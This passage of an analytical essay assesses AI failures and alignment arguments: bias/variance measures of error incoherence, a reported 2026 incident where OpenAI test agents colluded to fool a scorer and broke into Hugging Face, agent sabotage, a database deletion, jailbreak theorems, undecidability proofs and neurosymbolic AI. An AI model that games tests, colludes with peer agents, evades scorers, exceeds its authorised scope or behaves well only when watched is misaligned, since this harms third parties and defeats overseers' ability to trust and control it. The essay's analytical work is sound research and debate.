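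That is a survey of 11 people's opinions, and the people ranking coherence often disagreed with each other. Sohl-Dickstein himself pointed out that a clever animal may look incoherent only because people can't follow its reasons. He also called for experiments, and in 2026 he and others published some.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned the question into one that they could measure. They gave a model the same task many times and checked whether it went wrong in the same way each time. Their method splits a model's error into two parts:

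error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes are so scattered that they average out.

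Suppose a model answers the same five-option question ten times and gets it right six times. The four wrong answers might all be the same or all be different. To calculate the bias, we can write each answer as a list of five numbers, with 1 for the option the model picked and 0 for the others. If the four wrong answers are all the same, the average list is (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), while the correct list is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The squared bias is the squared distance between these lists, which is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

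| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six right, four wrong in the same way | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 60% |
| Six right, four wrong in different ways | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 75% |
| All ten wrong in the same way | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0% |

The model in the top row gave one wrong answer clearly more often than the others. More than half of its error still counts as variance, because it also gave the right answer six times, and those responses are inconsistent with that wrong answer.

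Hägele and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this split for their main results on multiple-choice questions, which is based on the same penalty, −ln *p*, as pretraining. They report that the different versions of the split gave similar results.

### What the experiments found

The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions from GPQA, general knowledge questions from MMLU, and programming problems from SWE-bench, where unit tests check the model's code. Other questions covered a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals.

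On all of these, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because models reason for longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length of reasoning. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

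Giving models a larger reasoning budget, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So perhaps unusually long reasoning is a sign that the model is confused, not a cause of erratic answers.

On easy MMLU questions, larger versions of Qwen3 made more consistent errors. On the hardest questions, the trend was noisy and either flat or reversed. Larger models were more accurate on both sets of questions.

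Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the transformers grew from about 47,000 parameters to 5 million, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the transformers learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

They also averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. In the example above with four different wrong answers, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.60 to 0.06 but leave the squared bias at 0.20. MAKER's voting on the Tower of Hanoi relies on the same effect. Combining answers doesn't correct a consistent mistake, and it is often impractical for an agent, which can't send an email ten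 times and average the results.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry. They make an important exception for goals that developers did train for by rewarding the wrong thing. They classify such errors as bias and expect them to matter relatively more as models improve. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind, so the experiments couldn't show how large it might be.

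### Does "incoherent" mean harmless?

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the paper defines "incoherence" technically, as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, but then draws conclusions as if the word had its ordinary meaning. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would hardly ever make a mistake, yet its errors would be at least 99.9% "incoherent". It wouldn't be a hot mess in the ordinary sense, and its high score is no reason to think that it couldn't carry out a harmful plan. By the same measure, a broken program that gives one answer to every question is perfectly coherent, because its answers never vary.

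One of the paper's authors replied that a model like this would still be safer than one with the proportions reversed. If it did pursue wrong goals, they would differ from one occasion to the next, and its efforts wouldn't build on each other. David Johnston, another commenter, supported this by arguing that a model that competently pursues a wrong goal should fail in the same way each time. His example was a game-playing agent that was supposed to collect a coin but had learned to run to the right. Scattered errors are therefore some evidence that a model doesn't have a strong wrong goal.

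This is a reasonable argument about goals that always show. But a goal that affects only some runs also produces mostly variance. If a model commits the same misconduct in a share *p* of its runs and behaves properly in the rest, the squared bias is proportional to *p*² and the variance to *p*(1 − *p*), which gives

error-incoherence = 1 − *p*

In Lynch and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment in 11 of 20 runs. If the sabotage counts as the same failure each time, the model scores 45%. A model that carried out equally careful sabotage in one run out of ten would score 90%, which looks like a hot mess. The score measures how often a model does the same wrong thing, so someone has to read the runs to find out whether it did it on purpose.

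A model that hides its goal is a harder case still. The author who replied said that a deceptive model easily fits the framework as a case of bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want. But as RobertM pointed out in his exchange with Johnston, such a model could look "incoherent" but friendly while anyone was measuring it. People could then use the framework to describe the danger but not to detect it. This is a serious gap because models now often recognise tests.

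### The dispute over model size and difficulty

RobertM also thought the paper overstated its results on size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. With Google's Gemma 3, for example, errors became more consistent as the models got larger on four of five groups of questions, and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. The author replied that incoherence rises with intelligence in two of the three settings in the paper's summary of the evidence. But those two are the 2023 survey of opinions and the experiment with tiny transformers. The third, which is the only one that tests actual language models, had mixed results. The safest reading is the author's more modest claim that greater intelligence doesn't consistently make errors more coherent.

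The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, but its cause is less clear. For some questions, a short argument may be able to support only one answer, while a long argument can support several. The answers from long attempts at those questions would then vary more, whichever model made them. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out, because the effect could occur within a single question. The correlation would then be real but provide little evidence about how models fail.

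The authors agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and one of them suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. They also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. They revised the blog post, which one of them admitted they had put together hastily. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later forum post, attributes much of the dispute to the word "coherence", which has several meanings, only one of which the paper studied.

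The paper usefully suggests asking, about any failure, whether the model would repeat it. It is a much weaker guide to what more capable systems will do, particularly because the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier.

### The deleted database

Actual incidents are harder to classify than test questions because they usually happen only once. No user asked for the harm in the incidents below. That makes them different from misuse, where the harmful aim is the person's, as when someone jailbreaks a model to get help with a weapon.

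Replit's coding assistant deleted a company's production database in 2025, despite instructions not to. Marcus's account fits this kind of failure best. Deleting the data doesn't seem to have served the task or any other goal, so it looks more like a mistake than a plan. As he would predict, the instructions did not prevent the deletion.

But a single deletion isn't enough to tell whether the error was bias or variance. To find out, someone would have to restore the same situation and run the agent again, perhaps 30 times. If it deleted the database in only one of those runs, a second agent that checked each command might well have caught the mistake. If it did so in 25 of them, a second copy of the same model would probably have approved the command. In either case, the company could have prevented the loss by not giving the agent permission to delete the database.

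### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented incident took place in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two outside research organisations published their findings on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most useful report on the agents' motives, because the investigators could examine the reasoning that the agents wrote before acting.

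OpenAI had given the agents a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves the break-in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness, though the test's makers hadn't intended this. Agents stuck with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

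OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they believed an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them if they simply submitted it, so hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked, which METR found mattered more to them than stealing answers.

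The agents were guarding against a scorer they had read about in the paper that describes ExploitGym, but OpenAI hadn't implemented that scorer. They could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

So the agents were mistaken about a fact, but they attacked deliberately. Their instructions clearly limited them to the specified weakness, and they discussed this limit at length while trying to get around it. METR concludes that they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical and joined it anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on LessWrong, mentions one agent that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious. Its reason for refusing shows that it understood the limit, and there is little reason to think that the others understood it less well.

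The incident therefore looks like reward-seeking combined with a knowing disregard of limits. But simple reward-seeking doesn't explain why some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, so that the rest could learn something about the scorer. METR found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers". One researcher noted that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this inclination, but METR didn't investigate whether it did.

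In the Hot Mess paper's terms, this was mostly bias. Of the 533 agents active on the message board around the time of the attack, over 90% joined in. If those had been independent runs, the formula above would give an error-incoherence below 10%. They weren't independent, because the agents read each other's messages, and one agent's bad idea could spread to the rest. This is a concern for any company that relies on several agents to check each other.

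The incident doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, who had warned about goals that developers reward by mistake. It is still unclear whether developers rewarded such a goal here, and METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

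METR's account also has weaknesses. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, and about 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model. METR warns that the model made errors, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and may have made them seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were.

### Incidents that are harder to read

OpenAI's agents had been improvising message boards since at least May 2026, according to researchers who spoke to METR. METR adds that similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and links to a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour in cyber tests. Random error is a less likely explanation when the same odd behaviour keeps appearing in models from different developers. The behaviour may still be partly innocent, because asking others for help is often a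 sensible way to solve a problem. Whether an agent was confused or disregarding a limit depends on whether it had reason to know that the contact was forbidden.

The cause is even less clear in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release after it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The model might have overstepped because it lost track of its instructions during a long task, or because overstepping was the quickest way to finish. The reported behaviour fits both explanations, since a model that deliberately breaches its limits in one run out of ten is also unreliable. It would help to know whether the model mentioned the limit before crossing it, and whether crossing it brought the task closer to completion.

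### Do these incidents confirm Marcus?

They support his practical advice. Developers gave agents plain instructions, and the agents didn't follow them and harmed other people's systems. Anyone deciding whether to connect such an agent to the internet can reasonably worry about this without knowing why it happened.

They give much less support to Marcus's explanation. He wrote about Claude as though failing to understand instructions and failing to follow them went together. The Replit deletion may fit that description. But at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents understood their instructions well enough to spend days trying to hide that they were breaking them. They divided up the work, passed on their notes and achieved things that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have managed. That is hard to do without some understanding of the situation.

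Marcus could reply that the agents' picture of the test was wrong in the one respect that mattered, since the scorer didn't exist. Some agents also crashed their own machines or got into conflicts over shared work, and none found a general way to fool the scorer in the period METR studied. But the agents got their false belief from the test's own documentation, and a careful person who read it might well have believed the same thing, so the belief is poor evidence for a defect peculiar to language models.

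His view that the problem is unreliability and not intelligence also fits the attack poorly, because the attack required both a disregard for limits and considerable skill. As models become more capable, the same disregard for instructions can do more damage, which is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. But the agents' goal was to pass a test, and nothing in METR's report suggests that they were pursuing anything as ambitious as power.

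If the agents had known how OpenAI really scored the test, they would have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, and the ones with impossible tasks could have handed in their flags and received full marks. More accurate beliefs would have prevented the break-in, but the agents would still have cheated, and OpenAI might have taken the scores as a sign of progress.

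## Do mathematical results show that alignment is impossible?

Experiments and incidents can show that developers haven't aligned their models, but they can't show that alignment is impossible. Several researchers have tried to settle the question with proofs. Some argue that training can't permanently remove bad behaviour, some that testing can't reveal what a model has learned, and some that no program can check whether another program is safe. The dispute is mostly about whether the assumptions behind these proofs hold for real systems.

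### Bringing back suppressed behaviour

Post-training can make harmful answers very rare, but it leaves them some probability. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions a long enough prompt can make them common again. They treat the model as a mixture of two parts:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

*P* is the probability that the model assigns to a piece of text. *P*₋ is the ill-behaved part of *P*, *P*₊ is the well-behaved part, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved part before any prompt.

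Imagine a document by an unknown author who is almost certainly polite but has a one-in-a-million chance of being vicious. A vicious opening sentence makes the vicious author more likely, and another makes that author more likely still. A program that predicts text well has to do this kind of Bayesian updating, because whoever wrote the opening will probably write the next sentence too. For the mixture, the rule is

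odds of the bad part after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × *P*₋(prompt)/*P*₊(prompt)

Suppose α is one in a million and each hostile sentence multiplies the odds by e, which is about 2.72. The bad part's share then grows like this:

| Hostile sentences | Share of the bad part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.015% |
| 10 | 2.2% |
| 14 | 55% |
| 18 | 98.5% |

The bad part reaches a probability of about 50% after about 14 sentences, because ln 1,000,000 is 13.8. Making α a thousand times smaller would add only about seven sentences.

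The main theorem gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work:

(1/β)(ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

Here β is the least that a hostile sentence adds, on average, to the logarithm of the odds, so it is 1 in the example. Wolf and colleagues score conduct from −1 to +1, and ε is how close the model's average score must come to the bad part's level. If ε is 0.1, the formula gives 13.8 + 2.3 + 1.4 = 17.5, which rounds up to 18 sentences. This is more than 14 because the theorem requires odds of 40 to 1 rather than even odds.

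Common defences raise the number of sentences an attacker needs but do not remove the problem. A system prompt raises it roughly in proportion to the prompt's length. If a developer generates *n* answers and shows the user the best one, the attacker needs only ln *n* / β more sentences, or about seven for 1,000 answers in the example. In a conversation, the model's refusals become part of the text and shift the odds back against the attacker, who then has to write more.

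Because nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, the researchers substituted a copy of Meta's Llama 2 that they had trained to be disagreeable, and used its output as prompts for the ordinary chat version. About three sentences were enough to make the chat version disagreeable too, or about four with a default system prompt. They also estimated that β was five times larger in the chat version than in the model before post-training. They conjecture from this that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

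### Does a real model have such a part?

The theorem requires not only some chance of a harmful answer, but also that the bad part stays bad after every possible prompt and that each new hostile sentence keeps adding evidence. Suppose the first sentence multiplies the odds by e, the next by the square root of e, the next by the fourth root of e, and so on. Together they can never multiply the odds by more than e², or about 7.4, so a one-in-a-million bad part would reach only about seven in a million, however long the prompt. Wolf and colleagues' theorem allows the evidence from each new sentence to shrink slowly, but not this fast.

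Post-training could also break the other condition, because it can teach a model to refuse when a user writes hostile text rather than continue in the same style. A model that always refused in such cases would have no part that kept behaving badly after hostile text.

The evidence on whether training achieves this is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained inoculated models on Hitler's biography, and the models returned to the Hitler persona nearly every time the inoculation prompt appeared, much as the theorem would predict. But Sinha and colleagues found that mistakes in the transcript no longer led reasoning versions of Qwen3 to make more, so training can weaken a model's tendency to continue a text as it began.

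The theorem also covers only the model itself. Showing the user the best of 1,000 answers fails when all 1,000 are bad, but a separate filter could reject them all. However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Ball and colleagues that some LLMs would respond to harmful prompts that no efficient filter could tell from harmless ones. Ball and colleagues built those models to have this weakness, so the proof doesn't show that commercial models have it.

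Developers could limit prompt length, but this would help only if α were extremely small. In the example, a limit of 100 sentences would keep the bad part's probability below 50% only if α were under about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. Such a limit would also rule out most work with documents.

The result is a good reason not to rely on a model's refusals alone against a determined attacker, and it may help explain why jailbreaks have lasted so long. It gives less reason to expect trouble when nobody is trying to cause it. Agents are a possible exception, because they read a lot of text that their users didn't write. Großmann quotes one of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. It identified the attack as out of scope but wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A message board full of misconduct might work like a hostile prompt, although METR didn't test this.

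### Telling the truth until a certain date

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an article in Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that even if a company tested a model for years and never saw it misbehave, it couldn't know whether the model was aligned. He compares two rules that a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. The model's behavior before that date would fit both rules equally well.

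No AI took power that night, but anyone can write the same rule with any of infinitely many later dates. Arvan adds that nobody has ever tested a model that really had power over humanity, so researchers can only extrapolate from simulations. He doesn't think examining the network's internals would help, because any interpretation of them also rests on a limited set of observations. He concludes that societies can control AI only as they control people, with police, armed forces and social incentives.

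Arvan makes the full argument in a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which he says is peer reviewed. He also claims there that misalignment is always far more likely than alignment, because for every aligned rule that fits the evidence there are infinitely many misaligned ones.

This is a version of the problem of induction. David Hume argued in the 18th century that past experience can't prove anything about the future without assuming that the future will resemble the past. In the 20th century, Nelson Goodman sharpened the problem with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald anyone has examined so far is both green and grue, yet people expect the next one to be green. Arvan's rule about lying has the same structure.

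His argument therefore applies to everything. An airliner that has made 10,000 safe flights fits the rule "fly safely 10,000 times, then crash", and a nurse with a spotless record fits a similar one. Arvan accepts this for people, so he recommends the same remedies for people and AI. But those remedies also depend on induction. A model that has always responded to deterrence also fits the rule "respond to deterrence until a certain date". If finite evidence is worthless for judging a model's honesty, it is also worthless for judging whether deterrence works.

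The comparison with aircraft only partly answers the worry, because engineers don't trust an airliner on its flight record alone. They also know how metal fatigues, and they can inspect a wing for cracks. Similarly, people don't worry that an old mechanical thermostat will start behaving differently on a certain date, because it has no part that can track the date. An LLM can often work out the date from what it reads, and even its developers understand how it works internally much less well than engineers understand a wing.

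### Some rules are likelier than others

Arvan is right that tests can't separate two rules that predict the same results. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the tests = odds before the tests × *P*(results | honest rule) / *P*(results | dated rule)

and the last fraction is 1 when both rules predict the results equally well. The odds therefore stay where they started. But they needn't have started out even, and the fact that there are infinitely many dated rules doesn't change that. Suppose the rule "start lying in year *n*" has a probability of 0.001/2ⁿ, counting years from now. All the infinitely many rules of this kind then have a combined probability of only 0.1%.

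Belrose and Pope (2024) show how badly counting can mislead in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were answering a similar argument, that training will probably produce a model that fakes good behaviour because many different goals would lead a model to do so. Joe Carlsmith had discussed this argument in a report on AI systems that fake good behaviour.

Their counterexample is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits, and almost all of those functions get most other sums wrong. If training picked one of them at random, a network would practically never learn to add, but networks do learn it.

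Belrose and Pope cite evidence that the bad solutions exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. The weights of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Yet in one experiment, the ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of the new data right.

This refutes Arvan's claim about probability, because the number of misaligned rules is weak evidence of how often training produces one. But Belrose and Pope go too far when they conclude that there is very little reason left to worry about such models, because refuting an argument for a high probability doesn't show that the probability is low. New sums also resemble the sums a model was trained on, whereas having real power is much less like anything in its training.

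Some rules of the kind Arvan describes are also quite plausible. Unlike a rule tied to a particular date, "behave well when someone may be checking" isn't arbitrary, because a grader can reward only the conduct it sees. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less often when peralice labelled a task as a benchmark. That result supports Arvan's worry but not his claim that no research can detect such a rule before it does harm, since a small experiment revealed it. Researchers can detect a hidden condition if they can vary it in a test. Arvan's argument is strongest for conditions that nobody can stage convincingly, such as actual power over a country's infrastructure.

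### Proof and probability

Regulators require evidence that an airliner will crash rarely enough, not proof that it will never crash, which nobody can provide. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion attempts, a company would need about 3 billion independent attempts without a failure. At one attempt per second, this would take 95 years, but 1,000 copies of a model running in parallel would finish in five weeks.

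So the number of tests is less of an obstacle for software than for aircraft. Making the tests representative of real use is harder, because models often recognise them. A person or another program also has to notice every failure.

Developers can reduce this problem by expanding a model's authority in small, reversible steps. Each step then provides evidence about conditions similar to those of the next. This works well for customer refunds, where the company loses some money on the first serious mistake and learns from it, but badly where the mistake could not be undone.

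How much evidence is enough depends on the stakes. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, a preprint (a paper that its author has posted before peer review), borrows a rule from the study of industrial accidents:

*F* × *N*ᵃ ≤ *k*

*F* is the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills *N* people, *k* is a constant and *a* is at least 1. If *a* is 1, an accident that would kill 1,000 times as many people has to be 1,000 times rarer. Yao concludes that the tolerable error rate falls towards zero as AI becomes able to do more harm. That trend seems right, but the tolerable rate for any particular system is still above zero. The reply that a system only needs to be safe with high probability therefore rebuts the claim that alignment is impossible, but it doesn't show that developers have enough evidence of safety for the most dangerous uses.

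### Why no program can check every program

In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. The proof resembles the diagonal argument about hallucination. If a checker could do this, someone could write a program that ran the checker on the program's own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted.

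*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends this result to harm. For any program *T*, one can build a new program that runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program does harm if and only if *T* stops. A perfect detector of harmful programs would therefore solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. Such problems are called "undecidable", meaning no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

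Rice's theorem, from 1953, covers much more. It applies to any property of what a program does, as opposed to how its code looks, that some programs have and others don't. No procedure can determine for every program whether the program has such a property. Safety is a property of this kind, however anyone defines it, as long as some programs are safe and others aren't.

The paper by Alfonseca and colleagues appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and its proof is short and easy to follow. But the proof also applies to people, which makes it awkward to use against AI in particular. The paper quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine, one that can carry out any program. By the same reasoning, no procedure could determine for every person and every set of instructions whether that person will do harm.

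The journal paper *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Turing's result and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. (Gödel showed that a consistent system of rules rich enough for arithmetic has statements it can neither prove nor refute.) But an undecidable problem can have many easy cases. For example, a program that prints "hello" and stops is clearly harmless. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that Turing's result doesn't rule out predicting some programs, because it means only that nobody can predict all of them.

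### Building something that people can check

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports*, accepts that no procedure can determine whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. It proposes building AI from a finite set of operations that have already been proved to be aligned, and requiring that the AI always stops after a finite number of steps. Similarly, an engineer doesn't need a method that can assess every conceivable heap of steel, because she can design a bridge that she knows how to assess.

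Always stopping isn't enough. Consider a program that receives a number *n*, runs some other program *T* for *n* steps, and does harm only if *T* has finished by then. It stops on every input, but checking that it is safe on all of them would again require finding out whether *T* ever stops. The proposal's safety guarantee therefore has to come mostly from the approved operations, and safe operations don't always combine safely. Reading a confidential file and sending an email can each be harmless, but doing one after the other can leak the file. The builders would have to prove that the combinations were safe too.

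*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint from June, argues that the proposal is insufficient. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could in principle check one fixed, finite system, although the check might take impossibly long. But a general AI might rewrite itself, and a certificate for the old version wouldn't cover the new one. He proves that no procedure can determine, for every system, whether it will remain safe after its next change. He also argues that a supervising AI wouldn't solve this, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and need its own supervisor.

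These results apply to a checker that must give a correct verdict on every system, not to one that can answer "not proved". A developer could reject any change to a system that lacked a proof of safety. The checker would reject some safe changes, but it would accept no unsafe ones if both it and the definition of safety were sound. It also wouldn't need to be as capable as the system it supervises, since checking the steps of a proof is usually much easier than finding them. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of arrangement but counts it as a sacrifice because it limits how the system can change.

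So the disagreement is about how much usefulness people would have to give up. Alfonseca and colleagues say that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They also claim, without proof, that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't work under such limits. But a very general system could propose plans while a restricted program controlled which actions it could take. That would require defining harm precisely enough, and Rice's theorem doesn't show whether anyone can.

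### Possible in principle but too slow

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to a single LLM with a limit on the length of its input and output. Such a model always stops and can receive only finitely many prompts, so in principle someone could test it on every one. This is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

Yao addresses this kind of obstacle and doesn't rely mainly on Rice's theorem. He argues that checking safety is "coNP-complete". Roughly, one bad input proves that a system is unsafe, but no known general method of ruling out bad inputs is always much faster than trying every combination. A system with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations. Yao assumes that a system counts as safe only if nobody could find an input that makes it cause a catastrophe. His result is also about the worst case, and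 particular systems may have a structure that makes them much easier to check.

Yao also argues that safe systems make up exactly 0% of all possible systems, so finding one is like trying to hit an infinitely thin target. This repeats the mistake in the counting argument. Functions that add correctly are also a vanishingly small share of the functions that fit 992 examples, yet training finds networks that add well because it doesn't search at random.

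He calls his central argument the Enumeration Paradox. People use machine learning when they can't write down all the rules for a task. But he argues that to teach a model a safety rule, they would need examples that cover it completely, and they couldn't produce those without first writing the rule down. If this were right, no network could learn grammar, since nobody has written down all the rules of English. People can often recognise a violation without being able to state the whole rule beforehand. The argument does show that examples alone can't guarantee good conduct in cases they don't cover.

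In his November 2026 preprint, Großmann relies on other people's theorems and interprets them more carefully than the title suggests. He stresses that they concern the worst case and that restricted systems may still be verifiable. He claims that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment in open-ended use. He also thinks that people disagree too much about values for there to be a single correct target, and that individually aligned AI systems could still do harm together. He therefore regards safety as continuous work rather than a problem to be solved once, which is probably how most safety engineers see aviation.

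### Do these results single out language models?

The theorem about mixtures comes closest. It assumes a model that infers from its prompt what sort of text to produce, which is what pretraining teaches an LLM to do. A route planner has no ill-behaved part that a hostile prompt could bring out. But an LLM that interpreted requests for the route planner could still be vulnerable. How much this mattered would depend on what the planner allowed the LLM to do.

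Arvan's argument gives Marcus a little support for preferring rules that people can read. Someone who reads a short program can check that it contains no instruction to start lying on a certain date, so they don't have to rely on its past behaviour. This advantage shrinks as programs grow, and it disappears when outsiders can't see the code. Regulators took years to discover that Volkswagen was selling diesel cars with conventional software that detected emissions tests and ran the pollution controls fully only during them.

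Rice's theorem doesn't help Marcus's argument, because it is about ordinary deterministic programs, the kind of software he wants to return to. It applies to a symbolic reasoner that can carry out any procedure on inputs of any length, but not to an LLM with a fixed limit on its input and output. A developer can make a product built on either one easier to check by restricting what it can do.

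## Would combining language models with symbolic reasoning make them reliable?

Although no program can check every other program, many programs check one particular thing very well. A spreadsheet, for example, adds up a column correctly however long it is. Marcus has argued since 2001 that AI should combine neural networks with software of this kind, in what researchers call a neurosymbolic system. The basic reason, according to *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025), is that neural networks learn well but generalise badly, while systems built on explicit symbols and rules generalise well but learn badly.

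### What Marcus asks for

Marcus (2020) gives the fullest version of his proposal in *The Next Decade in AI*, written when GPT-2 was the best-known language model. Told that six frogs were on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2 put the number of frogs at seventeen. Current models get this right, but Marcus was asking for four things that he thought no amount of extra data would supply.

Marcus starts with a hybrid architecture that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. A programmer who writes *y* = *x* + 2 has defined the result for every number, including numbers nobody has tried. A network trained on examples may or may not extend the pattern to those numbers. Marcus still includes networks because symbolic reasoning alone leaves open how a system learns.

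The second requirement is a large stock of abstract knowledge, much of it about causes. For example, a system should know that liquid will probably escape from a broken bottle. Marcus thinks a system should learn most of this knowledge but start with basic frameworks for space, time and causality. He wrote general axioms about containers with Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue. These were meant to let a program work out that water in a kettle with its lid on can only leave by the spout, even if the kettle has an unfamiliar shape.

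The system must then reason from this knowledge instead of memorising every case. Finally, it needs what Marcus calls cognitive models, which are running records of particular situations. Someone who hears that a shelf holds two books, and then that a friend has added another, updates the record to three. Marcus blames most of the failures of LLMs on their lack of these world models.

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, expanded the list to 16 requirements. Doug Lenat had by then spent four decades trying to give computers common sense, and this was one of his last papers. The 16 fall roughly into these groups:

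- The system should reason by deduction, by induction, by analogy and by looking for the best explanation, and do it fast enough for the job.
- It should represent meaning precisely. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" look alike, but all Swedes share one king. It should also handle what people believe, hope or plan, and the context in which a statement holds.
- It should weigh arguments for and against, and withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it.
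- It should explain each answer down to its sources, know the limits of its own knowledge, and keep track of what the person it is talking to knows.
- It should have broad knowledge, enough language and perception for its task, and explicit ethical principles that anyone affected can inspect.

No person meets all of these. Lenat and Marcus admit, for instance, that they expect fuller explanations from a machine than people usually expect from each other. They add in a footnote that a calculator has almost none of the 16 capabilities, yet people trust it because they understand what it is for. So a system can earn trust by doing less. The 16 requirements are for a general AI that people could trust with almost anything.

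### Forty years of writing down common sense

Lenat's project, Cyc, is the most serious attempt to meet these requirements with symbols alone. Starting in 1984, his staff wrote down things everyone knows and translated them into formal logic. One example from Lenat (1995) is that half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table.

The staff found such facts by looking for places where a writer had relied on the reader's common sense. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", the reader knows whose head is wet because horses have heads and barns don't. The staff would generalise this to something like "animals have heads" before entering it.

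Lenat and Marcus illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the question of whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. Cyc's rules include that people love their children, that a first step is a significant accomplishment, that an accomplishment by someone you love makes you happy, and that happy people smile. To prove that the person is smiling, Cyc assumes that they are not and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction. Users can read every step, so Cyc can explain why it reached its answer much better than an LLM can.

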